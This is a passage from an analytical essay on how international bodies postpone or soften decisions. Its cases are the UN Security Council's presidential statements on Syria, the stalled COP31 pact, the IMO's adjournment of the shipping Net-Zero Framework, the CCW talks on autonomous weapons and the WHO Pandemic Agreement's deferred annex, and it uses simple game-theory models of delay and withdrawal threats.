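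A low number of vetoes can also mean that sponsors have stopped putting contested drafts to a vote. In May 2026, 138 UN members apparently co-sponsored a draft on clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz, but its drafters never put it to a vote because China and Russia had raised concerns. Security Council Report found that the Council did not vote on any draft about Ukraine, the occupied Palestinian territory, Myanmar or Sudan in the first half of that year.

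### Whether a statement can bind

Security Council presidential statements are usually considered non-binding, and CFR Education's *How to Write a Presidential Statement*, a teaching guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes them that way. However, according to Sievers and Daws (2016), in *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language*, a text's legal effect depends on its content and not on its format, because the UN Charter refers only to "decisions" of the Security Council and never uses the word "resolution". In at least seven presidential statements in 2015, the Security Council used the word "demands", including demands that Boko Haram release its captives and that all parties in Mali stop fighting.

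In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice concluded that UN members had a legal duty to comply with UN Security Council resolution 276 of 1970, despite its mild wording. South Africa had refused to leave the territory after the UN ended its right to govern there. In the resolution, the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and called upon states to avoid any dealings with its government that were inconsistent with that finding. The Council did not cite Chapter VII, and "calls upon" is one of the weaker phrases it uses.

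The same test also considers the circumstances, so a strong verb is not enough to create a duty. If fifteen governments choose a presidential statement because they think it will not bind them, their choice is evidence that they did not intend to create one. The 2015 demands were also aimed partly at armed groups, which are not members of the UN and had not agreed to carry out its decisions. Sievers and Daws add that the Council puts most mandatory provisions into resolutions because governments widely believe these carry more weight.

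Venezuela's dissociation from the statement on Syria fits this reading. Its ambassador objected afterwards that the two paragraphs violated Syria's sovereignty and set a dangerous precedent, and Sievers and Daws describe the dissociation as a political reservation. If the statement had been a binding decision, Venezuela would have had to carry it out despite his objection. It is therefore reasonable to treat presidential statements as non-binding unless the wording and the debate clearly show that members meant to create a duty.

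### Syria in 2011 and 2012

Protests against Syria's government began in March 2011, and security forces soon fired on the crowds. In April, the Security Council's members could not agree on even a press statement. On 3 August, after the army had attacked the city of Hama, they adopted a presidential statement. It condemned the authorities' use of force against civilians, called for an immediate end to all violence and asked the Secretary-General to report back within seven days. Lebanon, then an elected member, dissociated itself from the statement but did not block it.

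The statement put Russia and China on record against the violence along with everyone else, but it contained no deadline for Syria, no penalty and no means of checking what happened on the ground. By December, more than 5,000 people had died, according to Navi Pillay, then the UN's human rights chief.

On 4 October, France, Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom put a draft resolution to the vote. They had already removed the sanctions from it, leaving a warning that the Council would review Syria's conduct after thirty days and consider its options, including measures under Article 41. Nine members voted in favour and four abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it. Russia's ambassador linked the vote to Libya, where the Council had authorized force to protect civilians that March and NATO had, in Russia's view, gone much further. He objected partly to what the resolution might later be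 used to justify, so removing the sanctions did not satisfy him.

On 4 February 2012, thirteen members of the Security Council voted for a draft resolution that supported an Arab League plan for a political transition in Syria. Its sponsors had added a line stating that it did not authorize force. Russia and China still vetoed it, and Russia complained that the draft made too few demands on the armed opposition. Later that month, the General Assembly backed the same plan but could only recommend it.

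The UN and the Arab League then appointed Kofi Annan, a former Secretary-General, as their envoy. He drew up a six-point plan that included a ceasefire, the withdrawal of heavy weapons from towns, humanitarian access and the release of detainees. It called for a Syrian-led political process but did not require President Bashar al-Assad to give up power. On 21 March, the Council endorsed the plan in a presidential statement, with Russia and China in agreement. Within a week, Annan's office announced that Syria had accepted it.

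After two resolutions had failed, the statement gave Annan the support of a united Council. The Council then used two resolutions, both adopted unanimously, to send observers. Resolution 2042, adopted on 14 April, two days after a ceasefire began, authorized an advance team of up to 30 unarmed military observers. Resolution 2043, adopted a week later, set up a mission of up to 300 observers for ninety days. The observers could report violations but had no power to stop them or protect anyone. By mid-June, the fighting had become so dangerous that the observers suspended their patrols.

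In July, Western members proposed renewing the mission under Chapter VII and threatening Syria with sanctions if it did not withdraw its heavy weapons within ten days. Russia and China vetoed this draft too. Security Council Report's *Security Council Statistics* lists it among three drafts on Syria that they blocked in 2011 and 2012. The mission closed in August.

The first observers followed only 24 days after the March statement, so the statement may have led to the resolutions. But Annan's plan also dropped the demand that had divided members in February, and Syria had since accepted the plan. Because the content and the format changed at the same time, it is impossible to tell from this case how much the softer format contributed by itself.

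### Why governments choose soft texts

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000) compare agreements on three dimensions. Obligation is how firmly an agreement binds its parties. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority it gives a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret and carry out the rules. Hard law scores high on all three, and an agreement becomes softer as any of them weakens. Declarations from AI summits, for example, are soft mainly because they create no legal obligation.

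The Syrian texts look like this on the three dimensions:

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement, August 2011 | None clear | Low: a general call to end violence | A report by the Secretary-General |
| Presidential statement, March 2012 | None clear | Moderate: a six-point plan | Support for an envoy |
| Resolutions 2042 and 2043, April 2012 | Limited: no use of Chapter VII | Higher: specific steps for troops and weapons | Up to 300 observers |
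| Vetoed draft, July 2012 | High: Chapter VII and a threat of sanctions | High: a ten-day deadline | A renewed observer mission |

Between August and April, Russia and China accepted a more precise text and let outsiders watch Syria's army, but they refused a strong obligation backed by sanctions. A council that cannot agree on whether a rule should bind may therefore still make progress on what the rule should contain and who should monitor it.

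Abbott and Snidal give several reasons for choosing soft law. It takes less time to negotiate, because members examine the wording of a binding text more carefully. It leaves governments more freedom to decide for themselves, and lets them try out a rule before committing to it when they are unsure how a problem will develop. It also makes compromise easier between states with different interests and levels of power. Abbott and Snidal accept that governments sometimes use soft law as a stage on the way to hard law, but argue that it is often the better choice in its own right.

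Charles Lipson's *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) gives four reasons for avoiding a formal treaty. Governments may want to agree quickly, avoid a visible pledge, escape ratification at home or keep the freedom to change the terms. One of his examples is the end of the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States privately told the Soviet Union that it would remove American missiles from Turkey. A treaty would have been slow, and the Senate would have had to debate the concession in public.

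The freedom to change course matters a great deal in the Security Council, but ratification does not, because the Council's decisions bind members without it. Once the Council has imposed sanctions with no end date, it can lift them only by another resolution, which any permanent member can veto, whereas a presidential statement simply becomes out of date. Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over lasting rules implies that members should also agree on a statement faster, because less depends on it. The press statement that took six months suggests that this is only a tendency, and that governments can care a lot about non-binding wording.

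A non-binding statement does little to reassure other governments. A binding commitment is more credible because a government loses something by breaking it. When a government signs only a statement, others have less reason to believe it will act, and less reason to accept burdens of their own.

### A step towards a rule or a substitute for one

Security Council members planned to issue their first text on women, peace and security as a presidential statement on 8 March 2000, International Women's Day. Some members opposed it, so the president read out a press statement at a UN media briefing instead. That October, the Council adopted resolution 1325 on the same subject. The resolution referred to the press statement and repeated its recommendation that peacekeepers receive special training on the protection and rights of women and children, according to Security Council Report.

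An early statement can help in this way because diplomats reuse agreed wording, and a government that has accepted a sentence once has difficulty explaining why it cannot accept it again. However, the Council did not adopt resolution 1325 under Chapter VII, so even this success fell far short of enforcement. Security Council Report calls the March statement possibly one of the most influential press statements the Council had ever issued, so it is weak evidence of what ordinary ones achieve. The opposition might also have faded by October without the statement.

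A statement can also reduce the pressure for a binding decision. Suppose two governments are holding out over the terms of a resolution and losing public support each month they fail to act. If they adopt a statement condemning the violence, they can point to it when journalists ask what they have done, and the criticism may ease. In the war of attrition model, a statement that halves both governments' monthly loss of support doubles the expected delay.

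The Council's record on Myanmar supports both readings. After the army seized power in February 2021, the Council agreed on a presidential statement, which Security Council Report called unusual. In December 2022, it adopted resolution 2669, which demanded an end to the violence, with China, India and Russia abstaining. This looks like progress from a statement to something stronger. But according to Security Council Report, months of work on a new resolution or presidential statement failed in 2025, largely because China and Russia resisted, and members agreed on only one press statement on the conflict. In 2026, Myanmar's representative told the General Assembly that "de facto vetoes" had paralysed the Council's work on his country. He put the death toll since the coup at 8,000, according to the United Nations.

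It is also unclear whether members who issue a statement would otherwise have adopted a resolution or nothing at all. The statement delays a binding decision only in the first case. Security Council Report finds that members usually choose a complex press statement when they cannot agree on a more formal text, or expect not to. It suggests that without this option the Council would in some cases have stayed silent, as it often did during the Cold War. This makes it more likely that members would otherwise have adopted nothing, although members who expect to fail may not try very hard to agree.

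To measure how often statements lead to rules, researchers would need to follow many statements for several years. They would also need to compare the outcomes with those of similar crises in which the Council issued no statement, because members may agree more easily on statements about crises where a resolution was already likely.

The annual totals allow only a rough check of whether members used statements as an easy substitute for resolutions. If they did, statements should have become more common as resolutions became rarer. In 2022, there were 17 fewer presidential statements than the year before and 7 more press statements, so members may have moved a few subjects to the less formal format. Press statements then fell sharply too. In recent years, disagreement seems to have reduced every kind of text, with little sign of one replacing another. However, the totals count condolences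 alongside serious political messages, and they don't measure whether a statement reduced the pressure to act in a particular crisis.

### COP31 in Antalya

The UN climate conference adopts its political texts by consensus, the same rule it uses for its other decisions. At COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, the Turkish and Australian presidency proposed two cover decisions, which set out a conference's overall political message, and called them the Antalya Pact. Talks ran almost 50 hours past the scheduled close. Members could not agree to adopt either decision, so the pact has no standing, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

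The main dispute was whether to repeat the commitment from the 2023 conference in Dubai to transition away from fossil fuels. The final draft did not mention fossil fuels, though it acknowledged that warming was likely to exceed 1.5°C. It also mentioned carbon capture and storage, which opponents feared would become an excuse to keep producing oil and gas. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the draft in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

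Observers disagree about who was responsible. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned fossil fuels. They report that many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact despite its weaknesses. Their publisher, the Third World Network, campaigns on behalf of developing countries. The European Parliament's research service, which also has a stake as part of an EU institution, attributes the failure in *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) to a small group that blocked any language on fossil fuels and a larger group that refused a text without it. The two accounts are compatible, because each group could stop the text and no wording satisfied both.

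For a country that wanted faster action, having no new text could be better than having a weak one, even though the text would not have forced anyone to close an oil field. The Dubai commitment already existed, and a new text that left it out could have looked like a retreat and become the starting point for the next talks. A non-binding text matters almost entirely for the message it sends, so making it less binding does not help when members disagree about the message.

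Refusing the text hurt even countries that had not caused the dispute, because the draft's calls for action on methane, forests, electrification and money for adapting to climate change were dropped too. Members had promised at the previous conference to triple adaptation finance by 2035. In Antalya, they could not agree on a baseline or a clear way to track progress, although Ghana's minister, speaking for African negotiators, complained that the draft pact also lacked a clear baseline. Jasper Inventor of Greenpeace said campaigners had "stopped a bad deal" but called leaving without a deal a failure for communities on the front lines, Mail & Guardian reported.

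The conference did adopt many of its other decisions. Chatterjee and Kung list seven texts on technology, as well as texts on the climate finance work programme, the Adaptation Fund, national adaptation plans and just transition, which means help for workers and communities affected by the move to clean energy. Carbon Brief considers the outcomes on just transition and on support after climate disasters fairly limited or procedural. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed up to a goal of meeting 35% of final energy demand with electricity by 2035. That pledge did not need consensus, because countries that disliked it could stay out.

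Members also failed to agree on the programme for cutting emissions, guidance for national climate plans, and reforms to how the conference makes decisions. They applied a draft rule that automatically puts unfinished items on the next session's agenda, so they will take up all three again at COP32.

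## Postponement through adjournments, extended mandates and deferred annexes

At COP31, unfinished items moved to the next session automatically under an existing rule. Usually, someone has to propose a postponement, and enough members have to support it or at least not object. Members can adjourn a meeting, extend the mandate of an expert group, or adopt a treaty and leave part of it for later. These methods require different levels of agreement and have different drawbacks for the members who wanted a decision.

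### Adjournment: the Net-Zero Framework for shipping

In April 2025, the IMO's environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, a set of draft amendments to Annex VI of the MARPOL convention. The framework would combine a fuel standard with a price on emissions for ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which emit 85% of the carbon dioxide from international shipping, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee, 83rd session (MEPC 83), 7-11 April 2025* (2025).

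The standard would set a looser and a stricter limit on the greenhouse gases that a ship's fuel emits per unit of energy, and would tighten each year from 2028 to 2035. At first, a ship would pay $100 a tonne for emissions between the two limits and $380 a tonne for emissions above the looser one. The money would go into a fund to reward the cleanest fuels and help developing countries.

In April, the committee approved the text by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, after the United States left the talks. The approval was not binding, but it allowed the IMO to circulate the text for adoption at an extraordinary session in October, where it would need a two-thirds majority. Supporters had reason to be confident because they had won 80% of the votes cast.

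Four days before the October session opened, three members of the US cabinet issued a joint statement against the framework. They listed measures Washington was considering against states that supported it, including visa restrictions for ships' crews, extra port fees and sanctions on officials. The United States called the framework's economic impact "disastrous" and threatened sanctions on countries that approved it, according to PortCalls' *Shipping emissions pact fails to get approval, talks to resume next year*.

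On 17 October, the last day of the session, members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. Lloyd's List reports that 21 abstained and eight did not attend. Russia, China and the big oil exporters supported the delay. Most EU countries opposed it, although Greece and Cyprus abstained.

Accounts differ on who initiated the IMO's one-year adjournment of the Net-Zero Framework. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) attributes the motion to Saudi Arabia. According to Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell (2025), Singapore moved to delay adoption and Saudi Arabia asked for a vote. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* says the IMO secretariat suggested the adjournment. These accounts are compatible if several people were looking for a way to avoid a decision that morning.

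The adjournment needed only a simple majority, according to ENGINE's *IMO Net-Zero Framework vote delayed by one year after chaos session*. That meant 54 of the 106 states voting for or against. Adopting the framework would have taken 71 of the same 106, so 36 opponents could have blocked it. For the framework to pass, at least 22 of the 57 states that voted to adjourn would have had to vote for adoption, or 15 if every abstaining state had also voted yes. This comparison is approximate because all IMO members can vote on an adjournment, but only treaty parties can vote on an amendment.

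Some of the 57 states that voted to adjourn were not firm opponents of the framework. Some had voted for it in April, according to Argus Media. China voted to adjourn, but a year later Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) listed it among the framework's supporters.

The adjournment may also have suited some states that still wanted the framework. The Maritime Executive reports that by the last day they could see they might not win convincingly, and a defeat could have ended the framework. According to ENGINE, Christiaan De Beukelaer, a shipping researcher at the University of Melbourne who attended the session, thought the states behind the delay meant to kill the framework. Both may be true, since a year's delay gives each side time to look for votes.

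Even if the vote had succeeded, states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could still have stopped the amendment by objecting in writing. Some delegations also wanted to replace MARPOL's usual tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, under which the rules would not take effect until two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's tonnage, had formally accepted them. A government that did nothing would then have helped the opponents. Bureau Veritas (2025), a company that certifies ships, reports that this dispute hardened the split between delegates. Members were due to vote on the acceptance procedure and then on the framework, but the meeting was adjourned before either vote.

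### Threatening members who vote for a rule

A threat of sanctions can stop a government from voting for a rule it supports. Suppose a rule is worth 100 to a small state, but its vote has only a 2% chance of deciding the outcome, so voting yes is worth 2 to it on average. If voting yes would bring a penalty of 3, the state does better by abstaining, even though it loses far more if the rule fails. When enough supporters reason this way, a rule that most members want can be defeated.

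A state that makes such a threat also does not have to punish anyone if it works. A roll call makes the threat easier to carry out, because everyone can see how each member voted. The example leaves out that governments also vote to please their own citizens or allies, which may be why 49 of them voted against adjourning anyway.

Some evidence suggests that the American threats changed votes. The framework had 63 votes in April 2025, but only 49 states opposed the adjournment in October. Members returned to the subject in spring 2026, with no adoption vote due. According to a University College London (UCL) count reported by Ship & Bunker, five had switched back to supporting the framework, ten had moved from abstention to support, and only two had moved the other way. Tristan Smith, a professor at UCL, said that "the pressure to reach a conclusion was not there". However, these figures come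 from answers to three different questions, and the UCL researchers support strong rules. Governments also had other reasons to change position, including elections and worries about fuel costs.

### From a year's delay to two

When the IMO adjourned, it announced that members would use the next twelve months to "work towards consensus" (IMO, 2025). Consensus is a higher bar than the two-thirds majority that MARPOL requires. According to National Law Review, Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers later argued that the framework lacked the consensus needed to put it into effect. In March 2026, the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework entirely.

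Members kept the framework under discussion at their spring session but did not vote on it. UCL counted 59 states that supported it as the basis for further work and 51 that wanted to reopen it. If those 110 states had voted the same way on adoption, the framework would have been 15 votes short. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reports that by September, observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported the framework's central idea, a common system that collects payments and rewards early adopters. Supporting an idea in a working group is easier than voting for a text that sets prices, so that support does not show that two-thirds would have voted yes.

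A second working group met from 23 to 27 November 2026, with nearly 1,400 registered participants, and ended without an agreed text. Japan and Singapore led informal talks during the week, but some states objected even to formally recognising a summary of those talks, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). Most states that spoke still supported the framework's original design. A minority, mainly oil producers, wanted a single emissions limit instead of two.

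The IMO had set aside Friday, 4 December, for the adjourned extraordinary session to resume if the committee confirmed it, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026). On 30 November, the opening morning of its regular meeting, the committee instead extended that meeting into the Friday. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) explains that this ruled out adoption that week because the IMO had circulated the amendments for the extraordinary session, not the regular one.

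The first adjournment shifted the burden of acting from the members who wanted to wait to those who wanted to decide. In October 2025, opponents needed 54 votes to stop a decision that was already on the agenda. In December 2026, the decision would return only if the committee put it back on the agenda, and changing the timetable was enough to prevent that.

The committee closed on 4 December with an outline for a new text. According to Carbon Brief, the outline would at first set a single limit for ships and later split it into two, but members have not chosen a date for the split or agreed on new targets. Companies could invest in projects that cut shipping emissions instead of paying into a common fund, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. One delegate told Carbon Brief that "no one really knows how it is supposed to work", and feared that small island states would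 be the last to benefit from investments that have to earn a return.

Working groups will meet from 31 March to 6 April 2027, and the committee will meet on 8 April and from 11 to 14 October. The adjourned session could resume on 15 October, but again only if the committee agrees, according to Libnanews' *Maritimer Transport : Die IMO berichtet über die Entscheidung zu einem globalen Kohlenstoffpreis* (2026). Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* notes that members would have to approve the new text in April to adopt it in October. This leaves almost no room for delay, because MARPOL requires the IMO to circulate an amendment at least six months before members consider it, and 8 April is only six months and one week before 15 October. If members adopt the text that day, it would enter into force in February 2029, after the usual sixteen months.

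### The Secretary-General's reason and the critics' answer

At a press conference on 4 December, IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez gave his reason for not putting the framework to a vote. He said members were looking for a compromise, and forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate the work that follows adoption, which includes writing guidelines, implementing the rules, and setting up ways to verify and certify fuels. "The more that the parties come together, the more progress we actually make", he added (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

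Critics answer that preserving unity also has drawbacks. In World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), ocean programme director Tom Pickerell warns that countries could negotiate a less ambitious version of a deal they had already reached. WSOC-TV (2026) quotes climate activist Andrew Nazdin as saying that "delay is the new denial". Tonga complained in writing that the new outline was "simply delaying the major fights til the next session".

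Dominguez has a strong point about the states that register ships. Liberia and Panama run two of the world's largest ship registers. An observer from a German conservation group counted both among the opponents, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026). They and other states with large registers might hold enough tonnage to stop the rules by objecting after a narrow vote. If the rules took effect, these states would have to certify ships under rules they had opposed.

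But MARPOL rules can apply to ships whose governments reject them. Countries that accept a rule must apply it to foreign ships in their ports, so that ships from outside the agreement get no better treatment. A ship registered in an objecting state could not easily avoid a rule that applied in Rotterdam, Shanghai and Santos. The IMO therefore needs unanimity less than Dominguez's argument implies, as long as the objectors' fleets make up less than half the world's tonnage.

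The outline from December 2026 also supports the critics. After waiting twenty months for broader agreement, supporters had exchanged a text with limits and prices for one with neither, and opponents still had not consented. Compromise may yet win enough votes to adopt something. So far, though, the postponement has diluted the text without producing the adopted decision that dilution usually brings.

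### What the delay costs

Regional rules and the existing MARPOL rules on ships' energy efficiency stay in force while members negotiate. The European Union has charged ships for emissions through its carbon market since 2024. The charge covers all emissions on voyages between two European ports and half of those on voyages between a European port and one elsewhere. Shipowners with mostly European routes already pay it, and the German shipowners' association worries about unfair competition. Members that want a global price can use regional pricing instead, but it covers only part of the world's shipping.

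The framework's entry into force has been delayed from 2027 to 2029, and ships would first have to comply in 2030 instead of 2028. Large ships last about 25 years, so an owner who orders an oil-burning ship during the delay may run it until the 2050s, when the IMO wants net emissions to reach zero. In 2025, oil and diesel made up 91.7% of the fuel that ships reported to the IMO, and biofuels made up 1.2%. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) describes the postponed price as one of the strongest incentives for owners to switch fuels.

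Some people in the industry are less worried. Jesse Fahnestock of the non-profit Global Maritime Forum said more delay "need not be catastrophic" (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*). Håkan Agnevall, head of the Finnish engine maker Wärtsilä, expects the postponement to affect the speed of the change more than its direction. His company sells equipment for cleaner ships, so he has an interest in saying this, but many owners are still ordering ships that can run on more than one fuel. Speed matters more to Tuvalu, which faces rising seas and would have received money from the fund. Its transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country might take the matter to international courts.

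### Extended mandate: autonomous weapons

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike. The parties have kept the subject with experts, renewing the experts' mandate every few years, and have never adjourned it for long.

| Year | What the parties agreed to do | What they settled about legal force |
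|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Hold an informal meeting of experts the following year | Nothing |
| 2016 | Set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts | Nothing |
| 2019 | Endorse eleven guiding principles and continue the talks | The principles are not binding |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and possible measures | Nothing, after supporters of treaty talks failed to get a mandate |
| 2023 | Work out elements of an instrument and report in 2026 | Left open |
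| 2026 | Draft an instrument within two years | Left open, with the experts to make a recommendation |

The formal group could not hold its first planned session, in August 2017, because too many parties had not paid their share of the costs. It produced the guiding principles two years later. They affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review new weapons for compliance with the law. They add that policy should not hold back civilian uses of the technology. Governments with opposite views on a ban could accept this list because most of the principles restated existing duties.

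Supporters of a treaty then tried to use their majority. In October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A News quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross as saying that 163 states called for these negotiations. Only about 65 UN members are outside the CCW, so even if all of them supported the resolution, close to 100 of the 163 states must be parties to the CCW.

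The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the parties to cancel several formal meetings early in the week. Similar objections had already kept the 2024 meeting informal. Negotiators finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

Nearly 100 countries supported talks on a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. If the CCW decided by a two-thirds vote, supporters would have needed 86 of its 128 parties and would probably have won. Because it decides by consensus, any one opponent could block the talks.

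The resulting mandate gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the CCW. This is progress from 2023, when the parties asked only for "elements of an instrument", but they still did not instruct the group to negotiate a treaty. The parties will have to decide whether the text is binding when the group reports, and the same opponents can object again then.

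Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that the parties had missed António Guterres's goal of a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but said the path to one was "still open". The Red Cross regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a ban, was disappointed and called the outcome the lowest common denominator, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Human Rights Watch also criticised the parties for putting off the problem while the technology moved ahead.

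Nakamitsu and the campaigners mostly agree on the facts but differ on whether two years of drafting will bring a treaty closer. A treaty would take time to write in any case, so the parties may lose little time if they decide in 2028 that the text should bind. But drafting is harder while that question is open, because governments that fear a binding outcome will resist precise wording in case it becomes law, and governments that want one may hold out for strict wording for the same reason.

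Until the parties decide, general humanitarian law still requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. The United States has long argued that this law already covers autonomous weapons and has preferred a non-binding code of conduct. If that view is right, the delay does less damage. The Red Cross wants specific rules in addition, including bans on unpredictable systems and on those that target people directly.

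Extending a mandate also requires consensus, so the opponents could have ended the talks by refusing to renew it. They may have agreed in order to keep the subject in the CCW. If the talks there ended, the 163 states could negotiate elsewhere under rules that give no state a veto, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. An open mandate gives those states a reason to stay, because the countries that build most of these weapons take part in the CCW and might not join a treaty made elsewhere.

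### Deferred annex: the WHO Pandemic Agreement

On 20 May 2025, the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, adopted a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. Governments had started work on it after Covid-19, with a deadline of May 2024. When they missed that deadline, the Assembly gave them up to another year. They finished the treaty by removing the details of its most disputed part, a system for sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them.

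Scientists need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus to develop tests, treatments and vaccines. Outbreaks often begin in countries that can supply the samples but cannot make or afford the products. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with the WHO's laboratories in 2007, partly because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to get. The WHO's members agreed on an arrangement for pandemic influenza in 2011, but it does not cover other diseases.

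Under Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. The article leaves the terms to an annex, including which pathogens are covered and what contracts users of pathogen samples must sign. Poorer countries wanted firm promises of products in exchange for samples, while countries with large drug industries wanted fast access to samples and fewer obligations for their companies.

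Before the treaty came to a vote, negotiators working by consensus had left out the annex because they could not settle its terms without losing countries whose laboratories or factories the system would need. Too few countries opposed the treaty as a whole to explain the omission. The Assembly can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and when Slovakia asked for a vote in committee the day before the adoption, 124 countries voted in favour, none against, and 11 abstained.

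In 2025 the Assembly asked a new working group to prepare the annex for its session in May 2026. This deferred the whole treaty, which opens for signature only after the Assembly has adopted the annex and then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Even the finished chapters on disease surveillance, health workers and supply chains cannot bind anyone before then.

This link protects the countries that want benefits. Without it, richer states could ratify the parts they liked and lose interest in the annex. But it also means that one dispute holds up everything else, including provisions that nobody opposed. Meanwhile, governments rely on the International Health Regulations, which are binding rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. Members strengthened these rules in 2024, but the rules do not guarantee anyone a share of vaccines.

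Both sides lose from the annex's delay because neither gets reliable access to what the other has. In the war of attrition model, such losses should speed up agreement, but here they are small until a pandemic begins and very large afterward. By then, the annex would come too late to shape the first response. Members may therefore feel little pressure to agree before a pandemic, when an agreement would be most useful.

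### How far the decision rule explains the delay

The CCW needs consensus and the IMO can vote, yet both have postponed their rules until at least 2027. The consensus requirement explains most of the CCW's delay. Supporters of a binding mandate had enough countries to win a two-thirds vote, and few countries opposed them, but a single objection was enough to block it.

The IMO's voting rule did not change between April and October 2025, so it cannot by itself explain why supporters lost their majority. The American threats are the most obvious change, although not the only one. The rule may explain why such threats were useful. The United States could block a text in the CCW alone, but to block the IMO framework it had to change how other governments voted.

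A two-thirds rule also gives a sizeable minority much of the blocking power that consensus gives a single country. The 51 states that wanted to reopen the framework in spring 2026 could have comfortably defeated it in a vote, so the ability to call one was of little use to its supporters.

Members sometimes choose not to vote even when the rules allow it. The WHO's members could have voted on a complete treaty and accepted that some countries would stay out, but the system for sharing pathogens would have worked badly without those countries. Dominguez made a similar argument about shipping, where it is weaker because ports can enforce the rules on foreign ships. Rules on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce on countries outside a treaty, because a foreign army's software cannot be inspected the way a ship in port can. Allowing the CCW to vote would therefore make a treaty easier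 to adopt but would not bring in the United States, Russia or Israel.

Nobody has called a vote on adopting the shipping rules, so it is unclear whether supporters lacked a two-thirds majority or had one and chose not to use it. If they lacked it, the two-thirds requirement still accounts for much of the delay. A vote at the session planned for October 2027 could help settle this.

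## Threats to withdraw unless terms change

Before the shipping vote of October 2025, the United States threatened to punish governments that supported the rules. A government can also pressure a council by threatening to leave unless the other members meet its terms. Some of these threats have won better terms, and others have ended in departure. Several led the other members to postpone the decision at issue.

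### When postponing costs less than conceding or refusing

A threat to leave is credible if the member would do better outside than on the present terms. Suppose membership is worth 3 to a government. Outside, it could gain 5 from its own deals but would lose 1 in goodwill, leaving it with 4, so the other members should take its threat seriously. If the terms it wants would raise the value of membership to 6, it would prefer staying on those terms to leaving.

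The other members should give way if the probability of exit times the loss from it exceeds the loss from conceding. For example, if they would lose 10 from an exit and its probability is 0.5, refusing means an average loss of 5, so they should concede if they would lose only 4 by doing so.

The others may also be able to postpone the decision, for example by ordering a review. Suppose this leaves them worse off by 2, because the problem continues during the delay. The member has less reason to leave while it might still get what it wants, so the probability of exit falls to 0.1.

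| Response | Direct cost | Probability of exit | Expected loss from exit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Concede | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Postpone | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |

Postponing has the lowest total in the table, but the table leaves out what happens when the review ends. If the member repeats its threat and the others then concede, the total rises to 6.6, which is higher than the total for refusing at the start. Postponing has a lower expected total than conceding immediately only if the threat has more than about a 72% chance of lapsing before the review ends, for example because a new government takes office. Officials who expect to have changed jobs by then may give little weight to the risk of a repeated threat.

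The table also assumes that a concession settles the matter. If giving way has a 30% chance of prompting another member to make an equally expensive demand, conceding costs 5.2 and refusing becomes cheaper. A concession is also worth less if the member might leave after getting it. Allowing for this, conceding is better than refusing only if

(p − s) × L > C

where p is the probability of exit if the others refuse, s is the probability if they concede, L is their loss from an exit and C is the cost of the concession. In the table, s is zero and the left side is 5. If s were 0.2, the left side would be 3, and a concession costing 4 would no longer be worthwhile.

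### What the counts of exits and threats show

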